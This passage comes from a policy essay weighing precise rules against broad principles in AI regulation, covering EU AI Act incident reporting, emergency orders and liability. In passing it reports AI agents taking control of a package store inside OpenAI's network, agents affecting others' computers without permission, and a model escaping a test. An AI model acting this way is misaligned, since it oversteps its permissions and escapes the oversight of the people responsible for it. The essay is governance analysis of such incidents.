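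Exact rules can also invite evasion. If the law exempts structured testing, a developer has a reason to describe risky internal work as a test. Congress could end the exemption whenever an agent affects someone else's computer without permission. That would clearly cover the Hugging Face case, but not the warning in June, when agents took control of a store of software packages inside OpenAI's own network.

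An open standard avoids some of these gaps but can give officials too much freedom. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic stated no safety standard, so the company could not have complied in advance.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely oversee how developers apply them, and adding more rules over time. They assume that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that more rules may be better if those assumptions are wrong.

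Schuett and colleagues' first assumption fits the events of 2026 well, but CAISI, the American testing office, is too small to provide much of the oversight they call for. Without enough people to check what companies do, each developer can end up deciding for itself what a duty to be "safe and secure" means. The case for starting with principles therefore depends heavily on their other recommendation, that governments urgently build up their capacity.

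How much vagueness matters also depends on the tool. A vague reporting duty is a modest problem, because a company in doubt can report the incident anyway. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A vague power to stop a model is much more serious, because the developer may lose billions of dollars before a court considers its objection. Pre-release approval has the same problem if nobody has set a pass mark.

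Negligence law is also vague, because "reasonable care" has no fixed meaning. But an independent court applies the standard after hearing both sides, and an official cannot use it to close a company overnight. The drawback is that a developer may learn what reasonable care required only by losing a case. Strict liability removes most of that uncertainty.

### Precision takes time

Making a law more precise can make it slower. Legislators adopted the AI Act in May 2024, but draft guidance on serious incidents did not appear until the autumn of 2025. Before then, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) described the Act's term "serious incident" as abstract. Under the draft, a malfunction can include "unexpected behaviors", according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious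 AI incidents* explains that violations of fundamental rights count only if they are significant and large-scale. The guidance covers high-risk systems such as recruitment software, so it clarifies little about a frontier model that escapes from a test.

A precise threshold can also be slow to apply. Before using the $100 million category in the Kill Switch Act, officials would have to add up the damage, which could take months if hundreds of companies had to check their computers. Officials could apply a vaguer threshold, such as "serious damage", more quickly, but they could also abuse it more easily.

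The opposite remedy, a broad and simple duty to report anything unexpected, could slow down the people who read the reports. If 20 developers each reported 500 unexpected events a year, they would file 10,000 reports. If the 38 people the EU added did nothing else and each checked five reports a week for 46 weeks, they would get through 8,740, and an urgent report could be left in the backlog. A narrower definition would reduce the number of reports, but it might exclude an important event.

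To avoid this, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer could send a brief notice at once and the details later, or combine minor events in a periodic report. Officials would then need a full account of only a few cases. This works if the brief notice gives them enough information to choose the right cases. But OpenAI's own staff let the test continue after the June alert, and an official reading a two-line notice might well have done the same.

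Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act makes a similar compromise by letting an emergency order last up to 45 days before the Secretary needs a written finding. The developer would face a vague standard for a short time, and the government would have to be more exact to extend the order. That is reasonable for a hosted model, which the developer can switch back on, but it works less well for open weights. If the order expires before officials finish their assessment, the developer can publish the weights the next day, and a finding a week later would come too late.
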